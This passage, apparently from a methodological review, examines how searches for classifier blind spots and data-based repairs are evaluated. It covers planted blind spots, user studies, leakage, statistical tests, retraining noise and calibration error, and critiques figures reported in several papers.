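Recall uses the union because a search may split one blind spot into several narrow groups. If a model fails on all zebras, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" each describe part of the blind spot, and a person who sees both can infer that the model fails on all zebras. A narrow group by itself can mislead. Plumb and colleagues point to a case in the Domino study where the planted group was people wearing glasses and the search returned men wearing glasses, which might lead a user to suspect a gender bias that the model doesn't have.

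Suppose a search of the 1,000 labelled pictures returns three groups. The first contains 45 white dogs and 5 white cats, all indoors. The second contains 25 white dogs on grass, and the third contains 15 black cats and 15 black dogs. For the white-dog blind spot, the indoor group has a precision of 0.9 and the grass group 1.0, so both belong to it. The larger group contains only about 56% of the 80 white dogs, but together the two contain 70, a recall of 0.875, so the search has covered that blind spot. The third group has a precision of only 0.5 for black cats, so it belongs to neither blind spot. The search has therefore covered one of the two blind spots, a discovery rate of 1/2, and one of its three groups belongs to neither, a false discovery rate of 1/3.

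With both thresholds at 0.5, the group of black animals would count as a find because it contains 15 of the 20 black cats. The discovery rate would rise to 1 and the false discovery rate would fall to 0, even though the search had returned the same pictures.

A search can also score fairly well without separating the blind spots. If it returns all 100 errors as one group, 80% of them are white dogs, which just meets the stricter threshold, so the discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 0. If the errors were 50 white dogs and 50 black cats, a single group of all of them would cover neither blind spot.

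These measures don't suit a search with a small query budget. Search A in the previous section found 50 white dogs, a recall of 0.625. Search B found 20 white dogs and 10 black cats, recalls of 0.25 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, both searches have a discovery rate of zero. No search with 50 queries could reach that threshold for the white dogs, because it would have to find 64 of them. Yet anyone who looked at what Search B found would know about both blind spots.

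### What the searches recovered

Plumb and colleagues compared their own search, PlaneSpot, with three existing ones, Spotlight, Barlow and Domino. PlaneSpot reduces the model's internal description of each picture to two dimensions, then clusters the pictures using those two dimensions and the model's confidence. Spotlight looks for dense regions with many errors, Barlow uses a decision tree, and Domino works as described above. Each search could return up to ten groups. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment with photographs, for which the researchers lowered both thresholds to 0.5.

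| Search | Discovery rate, generated pictures | False discovery rate, generated pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates are probably too low, because Plumb and colleagues left out every model on which a search covered no blind spot. For the other models, they counted only as many of the top-ranked groups as were needed to reach the discovery rate.

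All four searches did worse as the number of blind spots in a model rose from one to three. All but Spotlight also did worse on narrower blind spots, and all had trouble with blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. A common cause of failure was merging several blind spots into one group, as in the single group of 100 errors above. In the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% of the pictures were in such mixed groups. The researchers inspected ten of the worst cases by eye and could easily tell the blind spots apart in eight, so the information needed to separate them was available but the clustering hadn't used it.

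The searches also depended heavily on their settings. In a trial on 20 further models, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 when it ignored the model's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Plumb and colleagues could choose the better setting because they knew which blind spots had been planted. Someone searching a real model doesn't know its blind spots in advance, so a search may do worse in practice than its score in the table, even if that score is accurate.

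### From planted to natural blind spots

To test the searches on more realistic data, the researchers used photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. The models had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The researchers again planted blind spots with wrong training labels, for example on all zebras or on elephants with people. Every search found far fewer of them than on the generated pictures, even though the thresholds were easier. The researchers could no longer compute the false discovery rate, because a group that matched no planted blind spot might have matched a natural one.

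The ranking of the searches also changed, with Spotlight doing better than Domino on the generated pictures and much worse on the photographs. Plumb and colleagues attribute part of this to CLIP, which learned from images that probably resemble photographs more than drawings of squares. A poor result on generated pictures can therefore be due to the pictures as much as to the search. Other tests with planted blind spots produced different rankings. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* scored four searches by precision on dcbench and usually ranked its own search first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and, last, PlaneSpot, which won in the table above. The number of blind spots may explain some of this difference. Among models trained on photographs that had a single broad blind spot, Domino had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot, and Plumb and colleagues note that the Domino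 study tested only one planted group per model.

The general trends were more stable than the rankings. On both photographs and generated pictures, the searches did worse when a model had more blind spots and when its blind spots were narrower.

How the researchers planted the blind spots may also matter. The developers in the running example never show their model a white dog, and Maurer and Bennette trained a real network without black cats. Plumb and colleagues also left the chosen pictures out of the training data in 50 SpotCheck configurations, but this didn't produce the intended blind spots in any of them. Their models had probably learned to recognise squares well enough from the other pictures, whereas colour separated the classes perfectly in the cat and dog data. Mislabelling a random half of the chosen pictures worked in 36 of the 50 configurations, and mislabelling 30% worked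 in only five. Mislabelling all of them always worked, but few real blind spots arise that way, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether such blind spots differ from natural ones.

Even with photographs, the models learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 configurations, and the researchers dropped the other 25. Narrow blind spots were harder to plant, so the remaining set contains more broad ones, which favours searches that are good at finding them.

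A planted blind spot is also likely to be much more clear-cut than a natural one. The model fails on almost all the generated pictures inside the blind spot and hardly any outside it. The model has at most two other planted blind spots, and the designer chose the features that describe each one and ruled out competing descriptions. Recovering such groups is therefore at best a necessary test of a search, not a sufficient one. The discovery rate of 0.88 does not estimate the share of natural blind spots that PlaneSpot would find, and Plumb and colleagues warn against reading SpotCheck's figures that way.

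### Whether people can use the groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two of the same searches on natural errors. They trained a model on COCO without planting any blind spots, then showed 15 computer-science students groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found more images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general. This method doesn't require a list of true blind spots, but it can't reveal the ones that every search missed.

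The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching images to check 136 of them. The share of checked descriptions that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The result is still hard to reconcile with the results on photographs in the earlier test, where PlaneSpot had the higher discovery rate. The check might have favoured Domino slightly because the researchers used CLIP to look for matching images, although they confirmed each match by hand.

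Johnson and colleagues found no connection between whether a person can describe most images in a group and whether the model does badly on everything that fits the description. Earlier studies had often assumed that the first implied the second. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The likely reason is that these searches deliberately select errors. If a model is right on 90% of zebras with people and a search returns only the other 10%, the group looks coherent and the model seems to always fail on such pictures.

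The students also disagreed with each other. Three looked at each group, and all three described the same thing in only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. In 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. This disagreement weakens an assumption behind SpotCheck's recall formula, which gives full credit for several narrow groups on the grounds that a person will combine them.

### Newer tests for vision and language models

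*CB-SLICE* reports consistent improvements over earlier searches at recovering well-known biases in image classifiers. Its search works only on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then derive the label from those concepts. It identifies the concepts that most affect the wrong labels, clusters the errors by those concepts, and uses them to describe each cluster. This explains an error more directly than a caption from a separate model, but the search can describe failures only in terms of concepts the model predicts.

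*GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a public benchmark, GESD, in which experts defined groups from the actual failures of models that locate and outline objects in images, rather than planting blind spots. This removes the doubt about artificial blind spots, but the list may again be incomplete, and a search gets no credit for finding a real group the experts overlooked.

Many searches on large models are still tested without known blind spots to recover. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that another model gets wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and explored 11 types of skill that no other method had. These figures, like the error rates and cluster counts in *ProbeLLM*, show that a search found more than the alternatives, but they can't show what share of the model's weaknesses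 it missed.

With language models, researchers can invent a faulty model's results instead of training one. *EvalTree* (2025) starts with ten written descriptions of weaknesses for each of two test sets, one of mathematics problems and one of user requests. It identifies which items each weakness affects, then randomly marks every item right or wrong to imitate a model with exactly those weaknesses. As in SpotCheck, the full list of weaknesses the search should find is known, but here no real model made the errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) again uses an oracle. In its tests on toxic-language classification, a labeller says whether particular items belong to a group of errors, and the search uses the answers to find the rest of the group.

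Another option is to plant the difficulty in the questions. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in documents full of linked tables, and made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a list of question properties and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the properties among the questions to see how large a difference can arise by chance, and rechecks any larger differences on held-out questions. JANUS found the planted difficulty, as did standard statistical tests.

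A gap of 57.5 percentage points is very large, though, and Repantis and colleagues also tested JANUS on smaller ones. They simulated results in which one property raised the error rate, with 115 to 160 questions, as in their audits. JANUS confirmed a 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. It confirmed differences about 80% of the time only when they reached 36–37 points in two set-ups and 46–47 in the third. JANUS's failure to confirm any pattern on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, therefore doesn't rule out moderate weaknesses there.

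They also shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, a test that few planted evaluations include. With the numbers from the LongBench v2 audit, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials. This was higher than its chance of confirming a particular real difference of 15 points in the same set-up. Comparing against 1,000 shuffled properties instead of 100 reduced the rate of false reports to 3.7%.

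### Planting a blind spot to test a repair

Lippmann and colleagues planted blind spots in three classifiers to check a repair. They started with 25,000 film reviews and trained each classifier only on the reviews that didn't contain any of several hundred chosen words. The excluded words were negative for one classifier, positive for another and a mixture of both for the third. They used an older type of network with no previous training, so it couldn't have learned the missing words beforehand. For comparison, they trained one classifier on all the reviews and another on 2,500 random ones, about as many as remained after the removals.

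The researchers then wrote descriptions of the blind spots they had created, and a language model generated new training examples from them. They altered the test reviews with word-swapping software and, before and after retraining, counted errors made with a confidence of 0.65 or higher.

| Training data | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
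| Random 2,500 reviews | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Without positive words | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Without negative words | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Without a mixture of both | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

The experiment tests whether a correct description of a blind spot can lead to a useful repair, and the larger reductions in confident errors in the three biased classifiers support that. It doesn't test a search, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew where the blind spots were. The classifier trained on all the reviews had no planted blind spot, yet its confident errors also fell by more than half, so much of the reduction may be unrelated to closing a blind spot. The random classifier better controls for the effect of a small training set, and the biased classifiers improved by 42 to 49 percentage points more than it did.

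The planted blind spots were also unusually broad. Removing the chosen words eliminated 87–90% of the training reviews, so the supposed blind spot included most ordinary reviews. Yet the biased classifiers labelled 74–77% of the unaltered test reviews correctly, only slightly fewer than the random classifier's 79%. Lippmann and colleagues also counted errors over all the altered reviews, without separating those that contained the missing words.

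The experiment's other figures suggest that the count fell because the classifiers became less confident, which is the problem Chen described. Accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by no more than one percentage point after retraining, and the software changed the classifiers' labels almost as often as before. For the classifier trained on all the reviews, the software's success rate was 82.2% both before and after retraining, while the number of confident errors fell from 1,725 to 784. The retrained classifiers must therefore have made about as many errors on altered reviews as before, but with lower confidence. A person who reviews uncertain labels would now see more of these errors.

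## Counting confident errors before and after a repair

Researchers who repair a model without having planted its blind spots usually divide their labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They train the model on the first and search the second for confident errors. They then use those errors to produce more training data, and retrain the model. Finally, they count confident errors on the test set for the old and the new model, and check that accuracy hasn't dropped. The figure they publish is

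reduction = 1 − (confident errors after / confident errors before).

### Several percentages from one repair

Suppose the developers in the running example have no separate test set. They take the 50 white dogs that Search A found, add them to the training data with the right labels, retrain the model, and count its errors on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Reduction |
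|---|---|---|---|
| 50 white dogs found by Search A | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 other white dogs | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| 20 black cats | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All 1,000 pictures | 100 | 26 | 74% |

The 100% only means that the model has learned the pictures it trained on. The 80% is evidence that it has learned something about white dogs in general, which is what closing a blind spot requires. None of this learning carried over to the black cats. The overall 74% mixes these results, so it would be higher if Search A had found more of the white dogs, even if the model had learned no more about them.

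It is also too high as a forecast. In a fresh batch of 1,000 similar pictures, the model would have trained on none of the 80 white dogs. It would get about 16 of them wrong, along with 20 black cats, so errors would fall from 100 to 36, or by 64%. Leaving the 50 training pictures out of the original count makes the figure too low. Errors then fall from 50 to 26, or by 48%, because the search has taken most of the white dogs out of the pool. The developers need a test set that they put aside before the search began.

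They should also count new errors on the 900 pictures that the old model labelled correctly. There are none in this example, but retraining can easily cause some.

### Repeated rounds of search and repair

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, repeated the search and the retraining many times. They took photographs of birds, zebras, trains, airplanes, giraffes and clocks from COCO and trained a classifier on only the first three classes, so it was bound to mislabel the other three. They compared two measures of image similarity, one based on a neural network's description of the images and the other on captions that people had written. In each round, they considered only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.65 and picked the 100 pictures on which the two measures disagreed most. They moved these into the training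 data, with labels taken from the captions, retrained the classifier, and drew a new test set of about 1,000 pictures from those that remained.

In one version, the researchers added only pictures of the missing classes. Over nine rounds, wrong labels on those classes, at any confidence, fell from 529 to 95, and overall accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. But wrong labels on the three original classes rose from 29 to 59, raising the error rate there from 6% to 11%. When the researchers instead added problem pictures from all six classes, errors on the original classes still rose, to 53 after 19 rounds. The repair was clearly worthwhile overall, but the old classifier was better for someone who only cared about birds, zebras and trains.

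Redrawing the test set ensured that no test picture was in the training data at the time. However, the search kept removing problem pictures from the pool, so later test sets were probably a little easier, which a fixed test set would have avoided. The difference in difficulty can't explain the main result, because the first classifier could not have labelled any airplane correctly, however easy the picture.

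Han and colleagues also compared their search with the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues and the coverage search of Bansal and Weld. Their search found a larger number of confident errors, but the coverage search led to a better retrained classifier when up to 500 pictures were added. They attribute this to the coverage search spreading its picks more evenly over the missing classes. With more than 500 pictures, their own method did better. So a search that finds the most errors doesn't always find the best pictures for a repair.

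### Keeping training data out of the test

Counting errors on pictures the model has trained on is the simplest case of leakage, in which information about the test items gets into the training data. Other cases are harder to notice. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) examines models that outline camouflaged objects in images. One benchmark for this task, CHAMELEON, contains only 76 images, and 50 of them are altered copies of images in two widely used training sets. Exact hashing misses these copies because it compares file fingerprints, and any change to an image changes its fingerprint.

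Repairs that generate new data can cause leakage in another way. If a language model writes ten variations on a film review, the review and all its variations have to stay on the same side of the split. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a procedure that follows this rule for a model that reads text in images of documents. Xiaomi's developers divide the material by source document before they analyse any errors, and they keep near-duplicates and synthetic variants with their source. They train on one part and freeze the other as a hard validation set. After each attempted repair, they test the model on the frozen set and check whether it has got worse on anything else.

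This design is careful, but an automated agent uses the results to decide whether to accept the new data, change how it generates them or go back to the error analysis. With enough attempts, one will do well on the frozen set partly by luck. A claim about the final model would therefore need a separate test set that had no influence on these decisions.

### The main experiment of Lippmann and colleagues

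Lippmann and colleagues kept the search and the final count separate. They used three public datasets: MRPC (pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may or may not contain the answer). For each dataset, they trained two classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), both of which are now old models. The confidence threshold was 0.65.

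The researchers altered the texts with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug, which changes letters. They inspected 100 of the altered texts and found none whose true label had changed. This is reassuring, but up to about 3% of all the altered texts could still have a different true label.

Next, a paid participant or GPT-3.5 Turbo compared an original text with its altered version and wrote a hypothesis about what had misled the classifier. In one film review, for example, the alteration replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless", and GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that changes to particular adjectives had misled the classifier. The participant or GPT-3.5 Turbo then had to write a second hypothesis with a different cause, in the hope of reaching blind spots that the search had missed. For the same review, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed the word "hypocrite". Participants or GPT-3.5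 Turbo then wrote a new labelled text for each hypothesis.

The new texts increased each training set by 2%, or 73 texts for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. Automatic filters removed texts that were very short or too unlike the existing data. The filters didn't check whether the original classifier got the new texts wrong, so the texts aimed at undiscovered blind spots were educated guesses.

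The study with 168 human participants cost $1,072, and the same amount of material from GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $46. Neither sum includes labels for the validation set, because those came with the public datasets. A team that starts with unlabelled data would also have to pay for those labels.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the method of Han and colleagues into a simpler repair called relabelling. They took confident errors from the validation set, gave them the right labels and added them to the training data in a single batch, again up to 2% of the training data's size. The table shows the number of confident errors on altered test texts.

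| Task | Classifier | Alteration | Original | Relabelling | Model-written data | Human-written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | BERT | Words | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| MRPC | BERT | Letters | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
| MRPC | Llama 2 | Words | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| MRPC | Llama 2 | Letters | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
| IMDB | BERT | Words | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| IMDB | BERT | Letters | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
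| IMDB | Llama 2 | Words | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| IMDB | Llama 2 | Letters | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
| QNLI | BERT | Words | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| QNLI | BERT | Letters | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| QNLI | Llama 2 | Words | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
| QNLI | Llama 2 | Letters | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

Model-written data left fewer confident errors than relabelling in all 12 comparisons, and human-written data did so in nine. Relabelling still reduced the count every time, by 8% on average and by 27% on QNLI with BERT and altered letters. Because the test texts were new to the classifiers, this suggests that relabelled errors help a little with errors nobody has found, although Lippmann and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to.

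Human-written data did worse than relabelling in three of the four QNLI comparisons, and in one of them it increased the number of confident errors by 5.5%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that several participants had misunderstood the task. Such mistakes are hard to catch with the training data alone, and *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why. If the real training data contain no examples of some relevant kind of variation, no one can tell from the labels on synthetic examples whether a pattern in them is genuine or a consistent labelling mistake. Blind spots often lie where training data are missing, so a repair with synthetic data needs at least a few real examples with trustworthy labels.

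### Two ways to average twelve results

The average reduction in confident errors depends on the averaging method. The paper's results section counts each of the 12 comparisons equally and reports reductions of 23.4% with model-written data and 21.7% with human-written data. Adding up the errors from all 12 comparisons first gives a reduction of 22.4% with model-written data (from 14,099 to 10,941) and 15.4% with human-written data (from 14,099 to 11,928).

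The two methods give different results because they weight the tasks differently. MRPC accounts for only 18% of the original errors but a third of the comparisons, and it is the task on which human-written data did best. QNLI, where they did worst, accounts for 45% of the errors. Human-written data therefore look almost as good as model-written data in the equal-weight average, but clearly worse when the errors are pooled. The equal-weight average is better for judging how the repair does on a typical task, and the pooled figure is better for measuring what share of these particular errors it removed.

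The paper's introduction gives a third pair of figures, 22.37% and 15.78%, without a derivation. They are close to the pooled results but don't match them. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), an earlier version that covers only BERT, has a similar discrepancy. It gives averages of 19.54% for model-written data and 16.80% for human-written data. The first figure matches its table of counts, but the second should be 18.5% if calculated the same way. Both kinds of data reduced the count despite these discrepancies, but the gap between them is too uncertain for a precise comparison. The earlier version also mentions that a small minority of participants may have used ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have written some of the "human-written" data.

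The largest reduction in the study was 56%, for BERT on MRPC with human-written data and altered words. When letters were altered instead, the reduction was 14%. Lippmann and colleagues suggest that a few excellent human answers can make a big difference. For example, one participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference. Such answers may explain the 56%, but so could an unusual training run. In any case, the best of 12 results is probably partly luck, so it is a poor estimate of what the repair will achieve elsewhere.

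### Altered and unaltered texts

The accuracy figures in this experiment come from the unaltered test texts, and the error counts come from the altered ones. The classifiers retrained on written data made fewer confident errors on altered reviews, and their accuracy on unaltered ones stayed within one percentage point of the originals. But BERT also mislabelled about 5% of the 12,500 unaltered reviews, or about 600, and the paper doesn't report how many of those errors were confident before or after the repair, which would be the more relevant count for most users.

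Lippmann and colleagues also ran a new attack on each retrained classifier, so the altered texts differ before and after the repair, although they come from the same originals. Reusing the old altered texts would have been an easier test, because the software had tailored them to the old classifier's weaknesses. But with a new attack, the count depends on how the software behaves as well as on the classifier. TextFooler stops once the label has changed, so most of the wrong labels have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.65.

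TextFooler's changes left BERT right on only about 10% of the film reviews, both before and after the repair with model-written data. As in the experiment with planted blind spots, the repair had mainly made the classifier less confident in its errors. Counting the retrained classifier's errors on the texts altered before the repair as well would have shown whether the same changes still cause errors.

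Both counts would still cover only the kinds of errors that the two programs produce. The earlier version of the paper includes this point in a limitations section, which the 2025 version lacks. The programs swap words or change letters, so the hypotheses and the new training texts also lean towards such errors. A blind spot for sarcastic reviews, for example, could survive the procedure without affecting either count.

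### What "up to 32.7%" refers to

Chen extended this method with data valuation, a set of techniques for estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. Chen used the estimates to choose which training texts to attack and base new examples on, and to give valuable examples more weight during retraining. In the thesis, Chen claims to have reduced confident errors by up to 32.7% with no loss of accuracy.

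That figure comes from a spam classifier that Chen trained on emails and tested on text messages, using a confidence threshold of 0.9 instead of the thesis's usual 0.65. The table compares both thresholds for the full method, which combines selecting valuable texts with the weighting.

| Test set | Reduction at 0.65 | Reduction at 0.9 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.2% (10,024 to 9,906) | 20.3% (3,503 to 2,792) | 92.2% | 92.2% |
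| Text messages | 14.1% (1,684 to 1,446) | 32.7% (1,194 to 804) | 37.1% | 32.2% |

Accuracy on the text messages fell by almost five percentage points, which contradicts the claim that it stayed the same. It was also very low to begin with. A program that always chose the most common class, which makes up 86% of the messages, would have been right more than twice as often as the classifier. The film reviews are a better test, but the same repaired classifier could support a claim of 1% or 20% on them, depending on the threshold. Researchers can choose the threshold fairly only before they see the results.

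At 0.65, the best result of any variant was 15% on the text messages, 1.7% on the film reviews and 19% on MRPC. Chen attributes the MRPC result to a general loss of confidence, and accuracy there fell from 81.0% to 67.4%. Chen also recommends the weighting, saying that it reduced the count in every setting, but in one MRPC comparison the count rose from 371 to 387 when Chen added it.

The test sets may not have been entirely separate either. Chen used 317 text messages from the test set to calculate the data values, but still gives the test set's size as 5,574, which is the full collection. If the 317 messages stayed in the test set, they were used in both the repair and its evaluation, although they make up less than 6% of the total.

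The thesis includes a second trial of Lippmann and colleagues' original method, with DeepWordBug as the only attack. It reduced confident errors by 0.5% on the film reviews and by 4% on MRPC. In the main experiment, model-written data and altered letters reduced BERT's confident errors by 14% on the film reviews and by 6% on MRPC. This isn't an exact replication, because Chen trained the classifiers for fewer rounds, used a different language model to write the texts and used a smaller version of BERT for MRPC. It suggests that the effect on the film reviews depends heavily on such details.

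### Chance in the choice of test items

A different test set would have produced different counts. To judge whether a reduction is larger than chance would explain, researchers can compare the two models item by item. Let b be the number of test items on which the old model made a confident error and the new one does not, and c the number on which only the new one does. The remaining items are the same before and after, so they have no bearing on the change. If the repair had no effect, b and c would differ only by chance, and

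z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in 20. This is McNemar's test.

Suppose confident errors fall from 100 to 80. If the new model fixed 20 errors and made no new ones, z is 20/√20, or about 4.5, which is strong evidence of a real change. If it fixed 60 and made 40 new ones, the reduction is the same but z is only 2.0, which is borderline. Users would also face 40 confident errors on inputs the old model did not get confidently wrong.

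The totals alone aren't enough for this test. With model-written data on MRPC, BERT's confident errors under altered letters fell from 936 to 882, out of 1,725 sentence pairs. For that drop, z is 7.3 if the repair caused no new errors, but only 1.3 if the old and new errors overlap as little as the totals allow. Lippmann and colleagues publish one total for each model and no tests or intervals, so a reader can't tell which value is closer to the truth. The test would have been possible despite the fresh attacks, because each altered text can be matched to its original.

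A confidence interval is often more useful than a test, because it shows how large or small the effect could plausibly be. If the fresh batch of 1,000 pictures turned out as expected, with 64 of the 100 errors gone, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 55% to 73%. The intervals for individual blind spots are wider. The repair corrected 24 of the 30 white dogs that the model hadn't trained on, which is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 90%. It corrected none of the 20 black cats, but the true rate there could still be as high as 14%.

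These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 30 pictures show only three different dogs, the developers have much less information than 30 independent pictures would give them. They should calculate the interval by resampling dogs instead of pictures.

### Chance in retraining

McNemar's test can show that one trained model makes fewer confident errors than another, but not that the repair caused the difference, because retraining is partly random. A neural network usually starts from random values in at least some of its layers and sees its training examples in a random order, so two models trained on the same data will make somewhat different errors.

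Suppose developers retrain a model five times without adding any data and count 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 confident errors. If they then train one repaired model and it makes 88, the difference from the average of 100 is only about 1.5 standard deviations, and another run might well show no improvement. If they train five repaired models that average 88 errors with the same spread, the difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the added data helped.

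The main experiment of Lippmann and colleagues has one result for each combination of task, classifier, alteration and repair, but two of its figures give some indication of the size of the random differences. Before any repair, BERT's accuracy on unaltered film reviews is 94.84% in the TextFooler results and 95.40% in the DeepWordBug results, a difference of 70 reviews. The alterations don't affect this measurement, so the two figures should be identical if they refer to the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but separate training runs are a likely reason.

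The consistency of the results partly makes up for the missing repetitions. Model-written data reduced the count in all 12 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if each count were equally likely to rise or fall. The comparisons share datasets and methods, so they aren't fully independent, but random variation alone is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. It could still plausibly explain individual results, such as the 56% on MRPC.

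Chen noticed that the estimated data values changed between runs with identical settings, and fixed the random seed to make the results reproducible. But fixing the seed doesn't show how much the results would vary with another one, which is a concern when the reduction is only 1.2%.

### Whether the targeting made the difference

A reduction that holds up over many runs may still have little to do with the errors the search found. The 55% reduction in the classifier without a planted blind spot suggests as much. More data of any kind, or more varied data, might have a similar effect. To test this, researchers have to retrain the model on an equal amount of new data produced without using the search results. Lippmann and colleagues' main experiment lacks this comparison. Relabelling matches the amount of added data, but uses altered texts instead of newly written ones. A closer control would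 have been to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same number of ordinary film reviews, without showing it any errors.

*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* reports a comparison of this kind. With a fixed budget for synthetic images, one version of the repair generated images for the clusters on which the model did worst, and another spent the budget at random. Over 103 training runs, the difference between them was within the noise. Targeting changed the training set by concentrating the new images in fewer clusters, but the choice of clusters didn't matter. Showing this required a control with the same degree of concentration.

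The result concerns outlines of camouflaged objects, and a cluster that a model finds hard isn't necessarily a blind spot. If the training data contain no white dogs, adding white dogs will almost certainly help more than adding black ones. But Chen's results also give little support to selecting examples carefully. New texts based on the most valuable training examples left 10,404 confident errors on the film reviews, compared with 9,978 for texts based on randomly chosen errors and 10,024 with no new texts. On MRPC, the figures were 421, 371 and 387.

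## What calibration and abstention curves add

A count of confident errors ignores correct predictions and errors below the confidence threshold. It can therefore fall even when a classifier makes about as many mistakes as before, as it did in Lippmann and colleagues' work. Calibration measures and abstention curves use all the predictions. Calibration measures compare a model's confidence with the share of its labels that are right, and abstention curves show how many errors remain when the model withholds its least confident answers. Neither was designed to detect blind spots, and both can miss them, but together they expose some reductions that the count overstates.

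### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin they plot the average confidence against the share of labels that are right. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

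ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total across all bins, acc_b is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a model reports 0.82 on half its inputs and is always right on them, and reports 0.98 on the other half and is right 80% of the time. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.9 gives an ECE of 0.18.

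Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Chance shifts the share of correct labels in each bin, and the formula adds up the absolute deviations, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score on a finite test set. For example, if a model with a true accuracy of 90% makes 1,000 predictions with confidences close to 0.90, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.02 with ten bins of 100 predictions and about 0.07 with 100 bins of ten. A repair that lowers ECE from 0.05 to 0.03 may therefore have left calibration unchanged, especially if the two figures come from test sets of different sizes.

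Chen tried reliability diagrams as a measure of blind spots and abandoned them. The film-review curves for the original and retrained classifiers looked alike. On MRPC, two curves dropped sharply at high confidence, but one drop came from only four texts and the other from eight. This was a weak test of the diagrams because the repairs had reduced confident errors on the film reviews by less than 2%, which left little change to measure.

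### A calibration error of zero with two blind spots

In the running example, the classifier's confidence of 0.90 matches its overall accuracy, so its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal and its ECE is zero, even though it has two blind spots.

The two kinds of miscalibration cancel out. The model is always right on the 900 familiar pictures, so its confidence there is 0.10 too low, and it is always wrong on the other 100, so its confidence there is 0.90 too high. The total error is 90 in each direction (900 × 0.10 and 100 × 0.90). Narrower bins can't separate the two groups, because the model has the same confidence on every picture.

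ECE can also rise after a good repair, so anyone who judged by calibration alone could reject a repair that worked. If the developers retrain the model so that it gets the white dogs right but still reports 0.90 on everything, it labels 980 pictures correctly. Confident errors fall from 100 to 20, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.08 because the model is now underconfident.

### Fewer confident errors without a single new answer

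Now suppose that instead of retraining the model, the developers convert each confidence c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divide by 4 and convert back. A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.20. A quarter of that is 0.55, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.63.

At a threshold of 0.65, the number of confident errors drops from 100 to 0, but the model still calls every white dog a cat. Dividing a two-class model's log-odds by a positive number never lowers the confidence in the chosen label below 0.5, so no label changes. The rescaling does show up in ECE, which rises from 0 to about 0.27, the gap between 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.63.

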